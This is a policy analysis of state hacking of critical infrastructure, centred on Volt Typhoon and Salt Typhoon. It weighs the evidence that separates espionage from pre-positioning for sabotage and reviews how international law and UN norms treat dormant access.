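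China's better-documented accusation concerns the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps the national standard time that phone networks, banks and power companies rely on. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security said in a post that the NSA had been breaking into the center since 2022. *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time* (Cui, 2025), an article in the state-run China Daily, lists power outages and failed space launches among the possible consequences of such an attack. Fortune (2025) reported that the ministry claimed to have evidence but included none in the post.

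CNCERT, China's national computer emergency team, published a technical account the same day, which the state-run site Huanqiu carried under the title *铁证如山!美方网攻我国授时中心过程公布*. According to CNCERT, the hackers got into more than ten employees' phones and took a network administrator's login from one of the phones. Between April and August 2023 they logged in to an office computer more than 80 times. Then they began planting tools, and by mid-2024 they had reached the server that checks who may use the network. CNCERT counted 42 tools, modules and malicious files, published some server addresses, and described one tool as closely related to DanderSpritz, an NSA hacking platform.

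This is a serious attempt at proof, but outsiders can't check most of it. DanderSpritz leaked in 2017, so other hackers could have reused its code. Outsiders can't check much of the American case against Volt Typhoon either, but the governments of five countries endorsed those findings.

CNCERT also mostly described theft. It mentioned an attempt to attack the center's timing system but no damage, and said the hackers' aim was long-term infiltration to steal secrets. By August 2026 the Foreign Ministry was citing the case as American pre-positioning for "potential large-scale destructive operations". American agencies made a similar inference about Volt Typhoon, but with stronger grounds, because that group often took little except passwords.

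The American security company SentinelOne has criticized Chinese reports of this kind for relying on leaked American documents and omitting technical proof such as recorded network traffic. The Chinese security company Antiy objected that this standard accepts only one technical format as evidence. Leaked documents are good evidence of what the NSA can do, but they can't show that it broke into a particular computer in Xi'an.

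Other accusations were reported without evidence that readers could check. In March 2026, responding to the reported Pentagon talks, the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that the United States had already been pre-positioning in China's key infrastructure, according to MLex's *China raises 'serious concerns' over reported US AI plans targeting critical infrastructure* (2026). *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) quotes the Chinese security company 360 as saying that North American hackers had attacked energy, telecom and transport operators in 2025. An unnamed expert in the same article said that a group called NightEagle steals from Chinese technology companies, including AI developers.

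Beijing has condemned American "pre-positioning", and in doing so has accepted that preparing to sabotage infrastructure is a more serious charge than spying. The Foreign Ministry calls for dialogue but admits to no Chinese operation that it could offer to end, so the two governments may have little to negotiate about even though they agree on this point.

### The argument for restraint

Trump's remarks imply that nobody should make too much of hacking that both sides do. The Strategist, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, makes a similar observation but concludes that the United States should do less of it. It criticizes "persistent engagement", the policy of constantly confronting adversaries online. Supporters of the policy expect the consequences to teach rivals what the United States won't tolerate. The Strategist argues that rivals will instead learn that large-scale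 intrusions are normal, because they can see the United States complaining about intrusions into its own systems while trying to compromise similar ones in China.

The Strategist thinks hacking is unlikely to escalate into military conflict. It is more concerned that other governments will take up hacking too. It concedes that American restraint wouldn't change China's behavior much in the short term, so its practical advice is mostly about defense. It recommends stricter security standards for phone companies, more public money for research, and reconsidering the laws that shield software makers from liability.

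This argument was about Salt Typhoon, but it may apply better to pre-positioning. Governments may be less used to holding access to each other's power grids than to spying, and American conduct could still influence them.

The Strategist doesn't identify a government that expanded its hacking because it saw the United States do so, and Russia's behavior under Obama counts somewhat against the argument. According to the account carried by the NZ Herald, Cyber Command was largely limited to surveillance inside Russian networks until the last months of Obama's presidency. Obama was reluctant to hit back, partly because he feared that American infrastructure was more vulnerable than Russia's. Russian intrusions accelerated anyway. But Stuxnet and Nitro Zeus date from the same period, so Moscow had little reason to think the United States was restrained.

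### Whether American preparations are different

Defenders of the American position can reply that US forces prepare against military targets, while Volt Typhoon broke into small-town utilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a law for the 2012 budget year that subjects offensive cyber operations to the law of armed conflict. There is no public evidence that American hackers have broken into a foreign town's water plant, only an unsupported claim about water systems from the Harbin police.

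The United States could credibly ask China to stay out of town water plants, but on the public record it would have trouble asking the same for power grids. Nitro Zeus covered parts of Iran's grid as well as its air defenses, and its planners warned that civilians could suffer significantly. They knew little about how Iranian networks were connected, and a grid is easier to turn off than to restart. The Russian operation was also inside a power grid. In the April 2026 interview, Trump said that the United States could destroy every Iranian power plant in an hour, though he was talking about bombing rather than hacking. He said he didn't want to, because power plants take so long to rebuild.

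Another reply is that holding a capability differs from approving every use of it. The 2018 amendment supports this, since each operation still needs its own authorization. Under the rules that applied to Nitro Zeus, only the president could have ordered the attack, and the plan was shelved. Control over *placing* the implants seems to be looser. The defense secretary can now authorize clandestine operations without the president's approval, and two officials told the New York Times in 2019 that they believed Trump hadn't been briefed in any detail about the code in Russia's grid. Other officials said they hesitated to tell him much because he might cancel the operations or mention them to foreign officials.

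China could make the same reply about Volt Typhoon's unused access, and say that only Xi would ever give the order. If unused access is acceptable when Americans hold it, Washington can object only to its use. That does little to weaken the positions of Martin and Cary, who already want to deter the use of the access. It does more to weaken Vish's proposal, which would penalize China just for being in systems with no espionage value. Washington could still evict Chinese hackers, or even penalize China, purely out of self-interest. But it would struggle to persuade other governments that China had broken a rule unless it followed the rule itself, and the reported Pentagon talks suggest it doesn't intend to.

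Even if both governments agreed to stay out of each other's utilities, neither could easily check that the other had left. Herb Lin guessed that American implants stayed in Iranian networks after the nuclear deal removed the reason for them. If he was right, Iran would have had to find them itself.

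## Can access for spying be told from access for sabotage?

Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) argues that a government that finds foreign hackers in its networks often can't tell what they came for, and that this uncertainty could push two countries into a conflict neither wants. The book adapts an old idea from international relations, the "security dilemma", in which one country arms to protect itself, and its neighbor arms too because it can't tell whether the weapons are for defense.

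Buchanan starts from the preparation a cyberattack needs. An army can build a missile at home and choose the target later, but hackers who want to damage a particular system usually have to get into it early, study it, and sometimes test their code on a replica. So even a government that only wants the option of attacking has to break in well beforehand.

Governments also break into computers to defend their own networks. Buchanan describes a case from the documents Edward Snowden leaked, in which the NSA got into five computers that a Chinese group was using to launch its operations. The NSA found the group's future targets and the source code of its new tools. If the Chinese had discovered the NSA there, they could not easily have known that it was trying to protect American networks.

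Hackers who break in for one purpose can use the same access for another. The attackers who wiped data from computers at Saudi Aramco, Sony and the Sands casino company needed no more access, Buchanan notes, than they would have needed for an intrusion with defensive purposes.

Buchanan expects the victim's leaders to judge an intrusion by how much they trust the other country, how important the network is, and how threatening they find hacking in general. A review of his book for the Modern War Institute at West Point says that offensive and defensive intentions are almost impossible to tell apart once a state is inside a network, that intentions can change overnight, and that states therefore assume the worst.

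American agencies must have relied on something besides distrust of China when they assessed the two Typhoons. Both campaigns came from China and reached critical networks, yet the agencies judged Salt Typhoon to be espionage and Volt Typhoon to be preparation for sabotage.

### Where the two paths separate

A typical Volt Typhoon break-in would suit a spy as well as a saboteur up to and including the theft of the password database. After that, a spy would look for the email server or the files. A saboteur who wants to stop a pump or open a breaker has to learn how the equipment works and how to reach its controls.

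Specialists in industrial security use a model called the ICS Cyber Kill Chain, which divides attacks on industrial control systems (ICS) into two stages. Stage 1 covers breaking in and gathering information. In Stage 2, the hackers can develop and test an attack on particular control systems, according to SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*. Spying and preparation for sabotage can look identical throughout Stage 1, but it is much harder to think of a reason for a spy to do Stage 2 work.

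But the model describes attacks on physical equipment. Someone who only wants to erase a utility's office computers could do so with the administrator's password from Stage 1, and losing those computers might be enough to stop the utility from billing customers or dispatching repair crews. So an intruder who hasn't done any Stage 2 work isn't necessarily harmless.

### Five signs of purpose

The February 2024 advisory from CISA, NSA and FBI shows that, in assessing pre-positioning, the agencies looked at the target's intelligence value, what data the hackers took, whether the hackers moved toward operational technology (OT), and how long they lay dormant. The agencies didn't publish a formal test. Outside analysts often add a fifth sign, the organization responsible. Each of the five signs has a possible explanation other than preparing an attack.

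**Intelligence value of the target.** The agencies judged that Volt Typhoon's choice of victims didn't fit traditional espionage. A small water utility has few secrets that a foreign government would want. But the agencies also noted that some of the small victims provided critical services to larger organizations, so the hackers may have wanted a way into those organizations. They may also have entered whatever was badly defended. A target's intelligence value is a fairly strong sign of the hackers' purpose at a water plant but almost useless at a communications company, and communications was one of the four sectors where the agencies mainly found the group.

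**Data taken.** In one confirmed compromise, the hackers collected diagrams and documents about control systems, and about the relays and switchgear that protect a power network and switch parts of it on and off. They probably took these files away. In another compromise, they looked through folders containing construction drawings. The agencies concluded that the group mainly collects information that would help it cause physical effects later. Armed forces also gather such information for ordinary war planning, since a diagram could help them choose where to aim a missile. Still, stolen engineering documents are good evidence of what interested the intruder, and much better evidence than stolen passwords, which nearly every intruder wants.

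**Movement toward OT.** In the advisory's most detailed case, the hackers moved around a water utility's network for nine months. They eventually reached a server that managed many of the utility's other machines and was adjacent to its OT. There they listed the saved connections in PuTTY, a program administrators use to log in to remote equipment. The list may have given them a route to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

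The agencies thought the move to that server was probably strategic. But a server that controls many others would attract any intruder, and in a badly divided network a spy may come close to the pumps without looking for them, so being near OT proves little. Listing the connections is more suspicious, and trying vendors' default passwords on the control equipment itself, which the agencies also saw, is more suspicious still. Direct interaction with OT is the strongest of the five signs.

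Once Volt Typhoon had legitimate accounts, it did very little except refresh its access. For example, it copied one victim's password database twice in nine months. Montgomery (2026) told a House committee in April that the hackers were lying dormant "until Beijing decides the moment is right" and called this preparation of the battlefield.

Long inactivity on a network is also consistent with spying. An intelligence service might keep its access in case someone of interest starts using the network, or might have broken into more networks than it has staff to exploit. Volt Typhoon also deleted logs, so it may have been more active than it appeared. Repeated theft of fresh passwords shows that someone wanted the access to last, but not whether they wanted it for spying or sabotage.

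**The organization responsible** is the weakest of the five. Preparation for war seems more likely if the Chinese military ran a campaign, and spying seems more likely if the Ministry of State Security did. But armies also spy, and NSA and its partners found that the three companies linked to Salt Typhoon supply both the military and the ministry. Technical traces can also mislead, because several Chinese groups shared the KV Botnet (KrebsOnSecurity, 2024). Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) reports that the April 2026 advisory on covert networks described groups "such as Volt Typhoon and Flax Typhoon" using hijacked devices to spy and steal data. The American agencies attributed Volt Typhoon only to the Chinese state, so their finding about its purpose didn't depend on which organization ran it.

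The signs are more convincing when they appear together and across many victims. A quiet intruder in a single water utility could be a spy whose superiors lost interest. That explanation is less plausible when the same behavior appears at many utilities and some of the hackers are collecting switchgear diagrams. The agencies had high confidence in their conclusion about the campaign as a whole, which is easier to justify than the same confidence about any one break-in.

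Some officials went well beyond the published evidence. In the fall of 2023, national security adviser Jake Sullivan told telecom and technology executives at a secret White House meeting that Chinese hackers could shut down dozens of American ports, power grids and other targets at will, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in KSL's *Chinese hack of US telecoms compromised more firms than previously known*. The advisory published a few months later described one confirmed compromise in which the hackers had moved to a control system. Sullivan may have had better evidence that the public can't check.

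### Littleton, Massachusetts

The best-documented victim is the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, which serves two towns about 30 miles northwest of Boston. On a Friday in November 2023, a man who said he was from the FBI phoned its manager, Nick Lawler. He told Lawler that Volt Typhoon had hacked the utility along with about 200 other critical infrastructure organizations, and asked him to click a link. Lawler suspected a scam, according to the American Public Power Association, a trade group for community-owned utilities, but federal agents arrived the following Monday.

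The hackers had been in the network since February. Accounts of the case usually say they were there for more than 300 days, but at most 290 days passed between the start of February and the phone call. The longer figure probably includes the time after the discovery, when the network stayed exposed for about another month because federal officials asked to keep watching the hackers.

The stolen data included no sensitive customer information, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months*. Dragos, an industrial security company that helped investigate, told SecurityWeek that the hackers sought data on operating procedures and the grid's layout, which could show them exactly where to attack "when, or if" they decided to. Dragos had also seen the group take digital maps of energy systems from other victims.

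Accounts differ on how close the hackers got to the equipment. The CSIS account places them in the OT network, but Dragos's case study describes their activity as "close to the utility's OT". MITRE's *Dark Reading* summary of the case says barriers inside the network kept them out of the OT. But Lawler described a "flat" network in which an administrator's password gave access to everything, and Dragos listed the mixing of office and OT traffic among the utility's problems. The hackers seem to have come near the controls and might have been able to go further. None of these accounts describes them operating any equipment.

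The stolen data is the main reason to read this as preparation for disruption. The choice of target is harder to explain. Littleton's utility has no power plants and isn't part of the bulk electric system, the high-voltage network that supplies whole regions. Lawler didn't understand why such a utility would be a priority for the federal government. Cutting the power to two small towns would do little to slow an American fleet, which weakens the usual argument that hackers who enter a place with so few secrets must want to sabotage it.

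China might want access to many small utilities so that it could cause panic in all the places they serve at once. The hackers might have been practicing. Or they might have broken into Littleton's utility simply because they could, since an outside contractor had failed to update its firewall. The break-in is good evidence that Volt Typhoon collected information useful for disrupting a grid, but poor evidence that anyone in Beijing had chosen this particular town.

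### Closer to the controls

Stronger evidence came in February 2026, when Dragos (2026) reported that a group it calls Voltzite, which overlaps with Volt Typhoon, had reached Stage 2. The hackers got into American pipeline operations through cellular gateways, which connect remote equipment over the mobile phone network. From there they moved to engineering workstations, the computers engineers use to program control equipment. They manipulated the software to extract configuration files and alarm data, and investigated which operating conditions would trigger a shutdown.

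Industrial equipment often shuts itself down when, for example, the pressure gets too high. An intruder who knows the limits could cause a shutdown by pushing the equipment past them, or perhaps by making it appear to have exceeded them. The hackers studied what makes the process stop, and of all the public evidence about the group, this is the hardest to explain as espionage. A rival pipeline company might have some use for the configuration files, but that wouldn't explain the hackers' interest in what triggers a shutdown.

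Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it benefits when utilities worry about such intrusions. But it also has unusual access to their networks, and its account is specific about the devices and the data. A bigger problem is how much to infer from the theft of alarm data alone. A second group, which Dragos calls Azurite, also steals alarm data, and Dragos' *Launched* (2026) describes the data Azurite steals as "only useful for disrupting operations". But Azurite overlaps with Flax Typhoon, which American agencies have described mainly as stealing data. Either Flax Typhoon has also been preparing for sabotage, or such data has more uses than Dragos says.

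Dragos also found evidence that supports Buchanan. While responding to break-ins at American electric and water utilities, it saw a third group, Sylvanite, exploit flaws in widely used remote-access products and steal passwords. Sylvanite then handed its access to Voltzite for deeper intrusions into OT. A utility that caught Sylvanite in its first week would have seen an ordinary theft of passwords, with no sign on its network that a group interested in OT would follow.

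Many utilities won't catch either group. Rob Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, told reporters that Volt Typhoon was still "very active" and still getting into American infrastructure, according to The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*. He said "we will never find" some of the compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries. Several of the largest power companies can detect and remove the hackers, but Lee doubts that many water utilities ever will.

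Investigators learn most about the hackers' purpose from victims with good monitoring or outside help, who may not be typical. Littleton had installed sensors on its OT only a month or two before the FBI called. Without them, it would have known much less about where the hackers went.

### The meeting in Geneva

Technical evidence can show what hackers did but can only suggest what their superiors wanted. The closest thing to a Chinese statement of intent is the reported exchange in Geneva in December 2024 between Chinese officials and a delegation from the outgoing Biden administration.

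According to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*, the Americans were startled when the Chinese side linked the intrusions at American ports and utilities to US support for Taiwan. They were used to Chinese officials blaming criminals or accusing the United States of inventing the story. A former US official told the Wall Street Journal, in a passage Schneier quotes, that most of the delegation took the remarks as both a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan.

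If that account is right, it matters more as evidence of why the break-ins happened than of who was responsible, since American agencies considered responsibility settled. Governments don't usually explain their spying as a response to another country's policy. But linking the break-ins to Taiwan makes sense if China wanted the United States to worry about what might happen to its ports and water in a war.

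But the remarks were indirect, and the public knows of them only through anonymous Americans, who had already concluded that Volt Typhoon was preparing for a war over Taiwan and may have heard what they expected. A Chinese official could also have exploited that fear without knowing what the hackers were for. Washington had by then been warning about Volt Typhoon for a year and a half, and Beijing had little to lose by letting the Americans believe the warning. The exchange is decent evidence that China was willing to use the access as a threat in late 2024, but weaker evidence that it had sought the access for that purpose years earlier.

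### Internet providers and the Versa break-ins

The signs work best on water plants and pipelines. But in the summer of 2024, hackers attacked internet providers and IT contractors through a previously unknown flaw in Versa Director, which these companies use to manage their customers' networks. Lumen (2024) found four victims in the United States and one abroad, with the earliest activity on June 12. It attributed the break-ins to Volt Typhoon with moderate confidence.

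The hackers installed a tool that captured usernames and passwords before the program encrypted them. They could use these to enter the customers' networks as legitimate users. The tool could also load more code directly into the server's memory, where security software was unlikely to notice it.

Lumen researcher Ryan English said the hackers had targeted internet companies to spy on their customers, Satter reported for Reuters. An executive at another security company agreed that such access would allow "broad, silent surveillance". Lumen was less definite in its own analysis, writing that Versa Director would attract hackers who wanted to "view or control" networks on a large scale. KrebsOnSecurity reported the same break-ins alongside warnings that Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia.

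The evidence fits both espionage and preparation for sabotage. Internet providers are valuable to spies, the hackers took passwords, and Lumen reported no movement toward industrial controls. An investigator who knew only these facts would probably have called it espionage. The case for sabotage rests largely on attributing the campaign to Volt Typhoon, and Lumen was only moderately confident in that attribution. MITRE's *Versa Director Zero Day Exploitation*, an entry in a catalog that many security teams rely on, attributes the campaign to Volt Typhoon without qualification.

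Investigators concluded from Volt Typhoon's behavior at utilities that the group was preparing for sabotage. If they assume the same purpose wherever they find the group, their reasoning will be circular and they will miss any spying it does. Silent Train's operators, whose victims included both utilities and defense contractors, seem to have both spied and prepared for sabotage.

### The National Guard network

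Salt Typhoon raises the opposite problem. It was inside one US state's Army National Guard network from March to December 2024, according to a Department of Homeland Security memo described in Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hacks into National Guard systems a ‘serious escalation,’ experts warn* (2025). The Guard is a part-time military force that governors can call out in emergencies and the president can send to war.

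The hackers took administrators' passwords, network diagrams, a map of locations around the state, and personal information about the Guard's members. They also collected the network's traffic with the Guard networks in every other state and at least four territories.

Any foreign intelligence service would want to know who serves in the Guard and where its sites are. The passwords and diagrams resemble what Volt Typhoon took from utilities, and the memo warned that Salt Typhoon could use them to break into other Guard units. According to the memo, as quoted by MeriTalk, the group had already used stolen configuration files to get into other networks.

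The Guard also helps defend other people's computers. In about 14 states, its units work with fusion centers, where federal, state and local agencies share information about threats. In at least one state, the unit defends networks directly. The department warned that the break-in could undermine local efforts to protect critical infrastructure. China could attack a state's utilities more easily if it knew how their defenders worked and had the defenders' passwords.

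China may also have been spying for defense, in the sense Buchanan describes, to learn what American defenders knew about its hackers. The NSA once did similar spying by breaking into Chinese hackers' computers. This motive is plausible for a breach of a military unit that defends networks, though not of a town's water plant, which has no such information. The data fits espionage, defense and preparation for war about equally well. The breach is usually classified as espionage largely because of what Salt Typhoon did at the phone companies.

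### Routers that can be switched off

Even at the phone companies, the evidence of spying doesn't rule out sabotage. The hackers took call records and looked for wiretap requests, which shows they were collecting intelligence. But they also gained control of routers, and someone who can change a router's settings to copy traffic can generally change them to block it. Persistent access to a network would be useful for either spying or sabotage, and Forno's *What exactly is Salt Typhoon?* cites US officials who said the purpose was to give Chinese operatives such access to American telecommunications networks.

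At a water company, investigators can watch for an intruder moving from the office network to the systems that control the pumps. They can't watch for a similar move at a phone company, because a spy copies calls on the same machines that carry them. Investigators therefore lack the strongest of the five signs in telecommunications, the sector where both campaigns were active. An AI company's servers may present a similar problem.

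According to written testimony published by the Senate Commerce Committee, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea target communications infrastructure not only to collect information. But this claim about several countries' hackers doesn't show that Salt Typhoon planned to cut anyone's service, and no public evidence has emerged that it tried to.

Salt Typhoon also had a good reason not to cut off a network, because doing so would end the spying and alert the company. In peacetime, China would lose intelligence in exchange for an outage that engineers might repair in hours or days, but in the first days of a war over Taiwan, it might decide that the outage was worth more. In June 2025, during the conflict between Iran and Israel, a group that overlaps with Iranian state hackers used data-wiping malware against Israeli targets. Dragos regards this as an example of hackers quickly activating access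 they already had.

### Purpose, target or capability

Classifying intrusions by what the intruder could do would be simple, but it would count almost every serious intrusion as access for sabotage. Salt Typhoon could probably have cut off phone service, and a spy with an administrator's password can usually erase files as well as read them. The rule would also count as access for sabotage much of the spying that Washington considers legitimate when the NSA does it.

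Vish's proposal draws the line by target, which is easier to apply because investigators can identify which machine the hackers entered without guessing at their motives. But the target alone doesn't clearly show whether access to a phone company, an internet provider or the National Guard is for spying or sabotage, because all three are worth both spying on and disrupting.

Officials distinguish the two campaigns by their purpose, and that is the best way to describe the line between them. But nobody outside the Chinese government can observe purpose directly. Investigators have to infer it from the target and the hackers' behavior, and how well they can do that depends on the kind of network. For utilities and pipelines, the evidence that Volt Typhoon was preparing for disruption is now strong, mainly because of the engineering documents and the hackers' interest in shutdowns. For phone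 companies, the evidence that Salt Typhoon was spying is also strong, but it covers only what the group has done so far, and China could use any access that remains for another purpose.

Buchanan is therefore too pessimistic about campaigns that investigators have followed for years across many victims, but roughly right about a single intrusion that a company has just discovered. The company can't wait to learn the hackers' purpose. A phone company that finds hackers on a router carrying a city's calls has as much reason to remove them quickly as a water utility that finds them near its pumps.

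## What international law and agreed norms say

Once a government works out why an intruder was in its networks, it still has to decide whether the intruder broke any rule. If international law allowed spying but prohibited pre-positioning, Washington could treat the two campaigns differently on legal grounds, not just according to what it will tolerate. International lawyers mostly agree that no general rule forbids spying. They disagree about pre-positioning because the rules that might apply concern damage, coercion and threats, and a stolen but unused password is hard to fit under any of these.

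### Spying

No general treaty bans governments from spying on each other in peacetime. The usual reference is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a nonbinding study of how existing law applies to hacking. International lawyers wrote it at the invitation of the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a NATO-accredited research center in Estonia. Under its Rule 32, quoted in CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, peacetime spying by governments "does not per se violate international law", but "the method by which it is carried out might do so".

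So the legality of spying depends partly on how the spies get the information. If they wreck a server while copying its data, the damage may be illegal even though the copying isn't. International law also protects some information itself. An embassy's official correspondence is inviolable, as CCDCOE's *Scenario 02* explains, so spies can break the law by reading it even if they damage nothing.

International law seems to permit most of what Salt Typhoon did. The hackers copied information and, as far as the public knows, interrupted nobody's service. China would have a legal problem if its hackers took official diplomatic messages, and much of the bulk theft affected people around Washington, where there are many embassies. But no public account describes the theft of such messages, and the main victim would be the embassy's own government.

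Most countries make foreign spying a crime under their own laws, and the United States can indict a Chinese hacker even if the operation broke no international rule.

### Whether dormant access violates sovereignty

Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory, including the computers there. Rule 4 of the Tallinn Manual prohibits cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty, but lawyers disagree about whether international law contains such a separate rule.

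Schmitt and Vihul (2017), who edited the manual, defend the rule in *Respect for Sovereignty in Cyberspace*. They report that the experts behind the manual's first edition in 2013 unanimously accepted that a state can violate sovereignty in its own right. Jack Goldsmith and Alex Loomis challenge this in the Hoover Institution's *“Defend Forward” and Sovereignty*. They accept that international law protects sovereignty by restricting force and intervention, but doubt that it also prohibits operations that involve neither. Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, took the same position for the British government in 2018. If they are right, a foreign hacker doesn't break international law merely by being inside an American water plant's network.

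Dormant access would probably not count as a violation even under the manual's test, which depends on how far an operation infringes a state's territorial integrity and whether it interferes with government functions or takes them over. Under this test, installing malware isn't illegal in itself unless the target system stops working properly. Volt Typhoon rarely installed any malware, and the pumps and breakers kept running.

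The American government's own position makes it harder to accuse China of violating sovereignty. In 2016 Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that remote operations on devices in another country were not a "per se violation of international law", particularly if they had little or no effect. Visek (2024), in *International Law and Cyberspace*, notes that Egan also thought some operations could be illegal without amounting to force. Under this position, the NSA's spying abroad can be lawful, but so can Volt Typhoon's quiet access to utilities, unless Washington can explain why that access is different.

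The African Union took a much stricter position in 2024, declaring that any unauthorized access by a state to digital infrastructure on another state's territory is unlawful. Both Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon would be illegal under that view, while the American view largely excuses them, so neither supports the distinction Washington wants to draw between the two campaigns. According to CCDCOE's *Scenario 01*, governments haven't agreed on the criteria or threshold for deciding when a subtle remote operation violates sovereignty.

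The manual's test might even count more heavily against Salt Typhoon in one respect, because investigating spies is a government function and the group got into the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. Reading a list of wiretap requests doesn't stop the FBI from listening, so it probably isn't interference. The case for interference would be stronger if China used the list to warn its agents.

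### Whether it is coercion

International law also prohibits a state from intervening in another's affairs. An operation counts as intervention only if it is coercive and concerns something the victim state may decide for itself, such as its foreign policy.

CCDCOE's *Scenario 03* analyzes an invented case that resembles what Americans fear from Volt Typhoon. Intelligence officers from State B secretly install remote-control equipment in computers being shipped to State A's power company. Relations later worsen, and tens of thousands of homes lose power, many for days. Nobody is hurt and no equipment breaks. CCDCOE concludes that the blackout's legality depends on its purpose. If State B wanted to make State A change its policing or foreign policy, the blackout was an unlawful intervention, even if State A never gave in.

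The hidden equipment is much harder to call coercive before the blackout, because State A didn't know about it and so had no reason to change any policy because of it. The United States was in the same position with Volt Typhoon until it found the hackers.

Once the victim knows about the access, the attacker can use it to apply pressure. At the Geneva meeting in December 2024, Chinese officials reportedly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, which is a matter of foreign policy. If they meant that American ports and water systems would stay at risk until that support ended, Washington could argue that China was trying to coerce it, though an indirect remark about why hackers are in a network falls short of a demand.

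### Whether it can be a threat of force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits both the use of force and the threat of it. Hollis and van Benthem (2021) argue in *What Would Happen If States Started Looking at Cyber Operations* that lawyers have spent decades on the use of force online while almost ignoring threats. They wrote after the SolarWinds break-in, in which the hackers' backdoor let them read victims' data, disable services and restart machines. The known victims apparently lost only data. Hollis and van Benthem ask whether the mere presence of a backdoor might be a threat if it would let its owner cause destruction or deaths.

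The Tallinn Manual accepts that a cyber operation can itself convey a threat, without words. Lawyers can infer the intention from outward signs. An international inquiry into the 2008 war in Georgia listed some signs that a show of force is hostile: the activity is unusual, suspiciously timed or growing; it happens nearby and in the form a real clash would take; and it is easy to connect to a foreign policy message.

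Volt Typhoon fits much of this description. It sought access to infrastructure that American forces would need in a war over Taiwan, and kept that access for years. Hollis and van Benthem also point out that hackers put the means of attack inside the other country, whereas warships on patrol stay outside its borders. Hollis and van Benthem would look closely at any break-in at a water filtration or nuclear power plant, even if the only evidence so far was of data theft.

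Secrecy is the most obvious difficulty with treating pre-positioning as a threat of force. The inquiry on Georgia treated a threat as credible if it made the other side expect force in response to some challenge. Volt Typhoon's operators deleted logs and hid among legitimate users, so they were evidently not trying to create that expectation. Skingsley's *Cyber-rattling* (2024), a journal article on whether pre-positioning can be a threat of force, describes pre-positioning as installing code for later hostile use. A stolen password is even less visible as a threat than installed code.

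The reported American operation in Russia's power grid arguably fits the argument better, since some officials called the code there a signal to Moscow.

The threatened act must also be a use of force, and a blackout may not qualify. CCDCOE doubts that State B's would, because it caused no physical damage or injury. Australia's official position, quoted in CCDCOE's *Use of force*, is broader because it considers damage to a country's "critical infrastructure and/or functioning". Bringing down a grid could also kill hospital patients, and those deaths would make it much easier to call the attack a use of force. Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, write that governments do not agree on where the threshold lies.

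Finally, the threatened force has to be unlawful. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that a threat is illegal if carrying it out would be illegal, so a state may threaten to defend itself. China could claim that it would use its access only in self-defense. Few people in Washington would believe this if China had started the war by invading Taiwan, but the United States relies on the same principle when it prepares operations against other countries.

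Despite these problems, the argument about threats comes closest to the distinction American officials draw. It takes account of the target and the surrounding politics, so it could cover an intrusion into a water plant but not one into a database of call records. But Hollis and van Benthem concede that nobody has worked out a precise threshold, and present their argument as a call for governments to start discussing one.

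### The UN norm on infrastructure

In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including one American and one Chinese, agreed on voluntary norms for how states should behave online. Under the norm on infrastructure, a state should not conduct or knowingly support activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or otherwise impairs its use and operation in serving the public. The UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) repeats this wording.

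An intruder who sits quietly in a utility's network hasn't damaged anything or impaired its service. The experts were evidently concerned with services to the public, and customers still get their water while the utility replaces equipment and changes every password, even if a lawyer might count that work as harm to the utility. The norm also leaves out most of Salt Typhoon, because the phones kept working.

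The norm also covers only a state's activity that is "contrary to its obligations under international law". To condemn dormant access under the norm, a government must first show that the access breaks some other rule, which depends on the arguments over sovereignty, coercion and force. Vish's op-ed for the Institute for Security and Technology treats the norm as a ban on deliberately harming civilian infrastructure, and proposes a red line that would go further by ruling out merely being present in that infrastructure's networks.

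CCDCOE also concludes that states have no binding duty to keep out of each other's critical infrastructure. The experts wrote "should", and their job was to propose voluntary norms. States could still create a binding rule through their conduct, but only if they acted as though the law required it. CCDCOE found that operations against infrastructure were frequent and that governments had seldom condemned them specifically. Its examples date from 2017 or earlier, and Western governments have since condemned Volt Typhoon loudly. But they would help create a binding rule only if they called pre-positioning illegal, not just dangerous.

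Under another norm, which may be more useful against contractors, a state should respond to reasonable requests to curb attacks from its territory on another country's infrastructure. Washington could ask Beijing to act against a named company without proving that the Chinese government ordered the hacking, though Beijing could still deny that the company was involved.

### What later UN talks changed

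In February 2025, governments discussed what to put in the working group's final report. According to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Tenth substantive session of the Open-ended Working Group*, Australia asked them to acknowledge pre-positioning on civilian infrastructure, such as industrial control systems, where there was "no justifiable reason for cyber intrusions". Canada said that hackers working for states were very likely pre-positioning in Canadian and allied networks. It warned that others could see this as escalatory and said it undermined confidence between states, but didn't call it illegal.

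Governments adopted the final report by consensus that July. In its sections on threats, norms and law, they expressed concern about attacks on operational technology, data centers, firewalls and routers, and about harmful functions hidden in products, but these sections never mention pre-positioning. Governments agreed that conduct short of force may still violate sovereignty or the ban on intervention "depending on the circumstances", but didn't specify which circumstances.

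The way governments negotiated the report helps explain the omission. *Existing and potential threats* (Persi Paoli, Rafiq and Igwe, 2026) describes how the talks shifted from who was responsible for an attack toward its effects. This made agreement easier among governments that accuse one another of hacking, and the final text avoids politically sensitive descriptions. But pre-positioning has few visible effects until someone uses the access. It is alarming because of who holds the access and why, the subjects governments found hardest to agree on.

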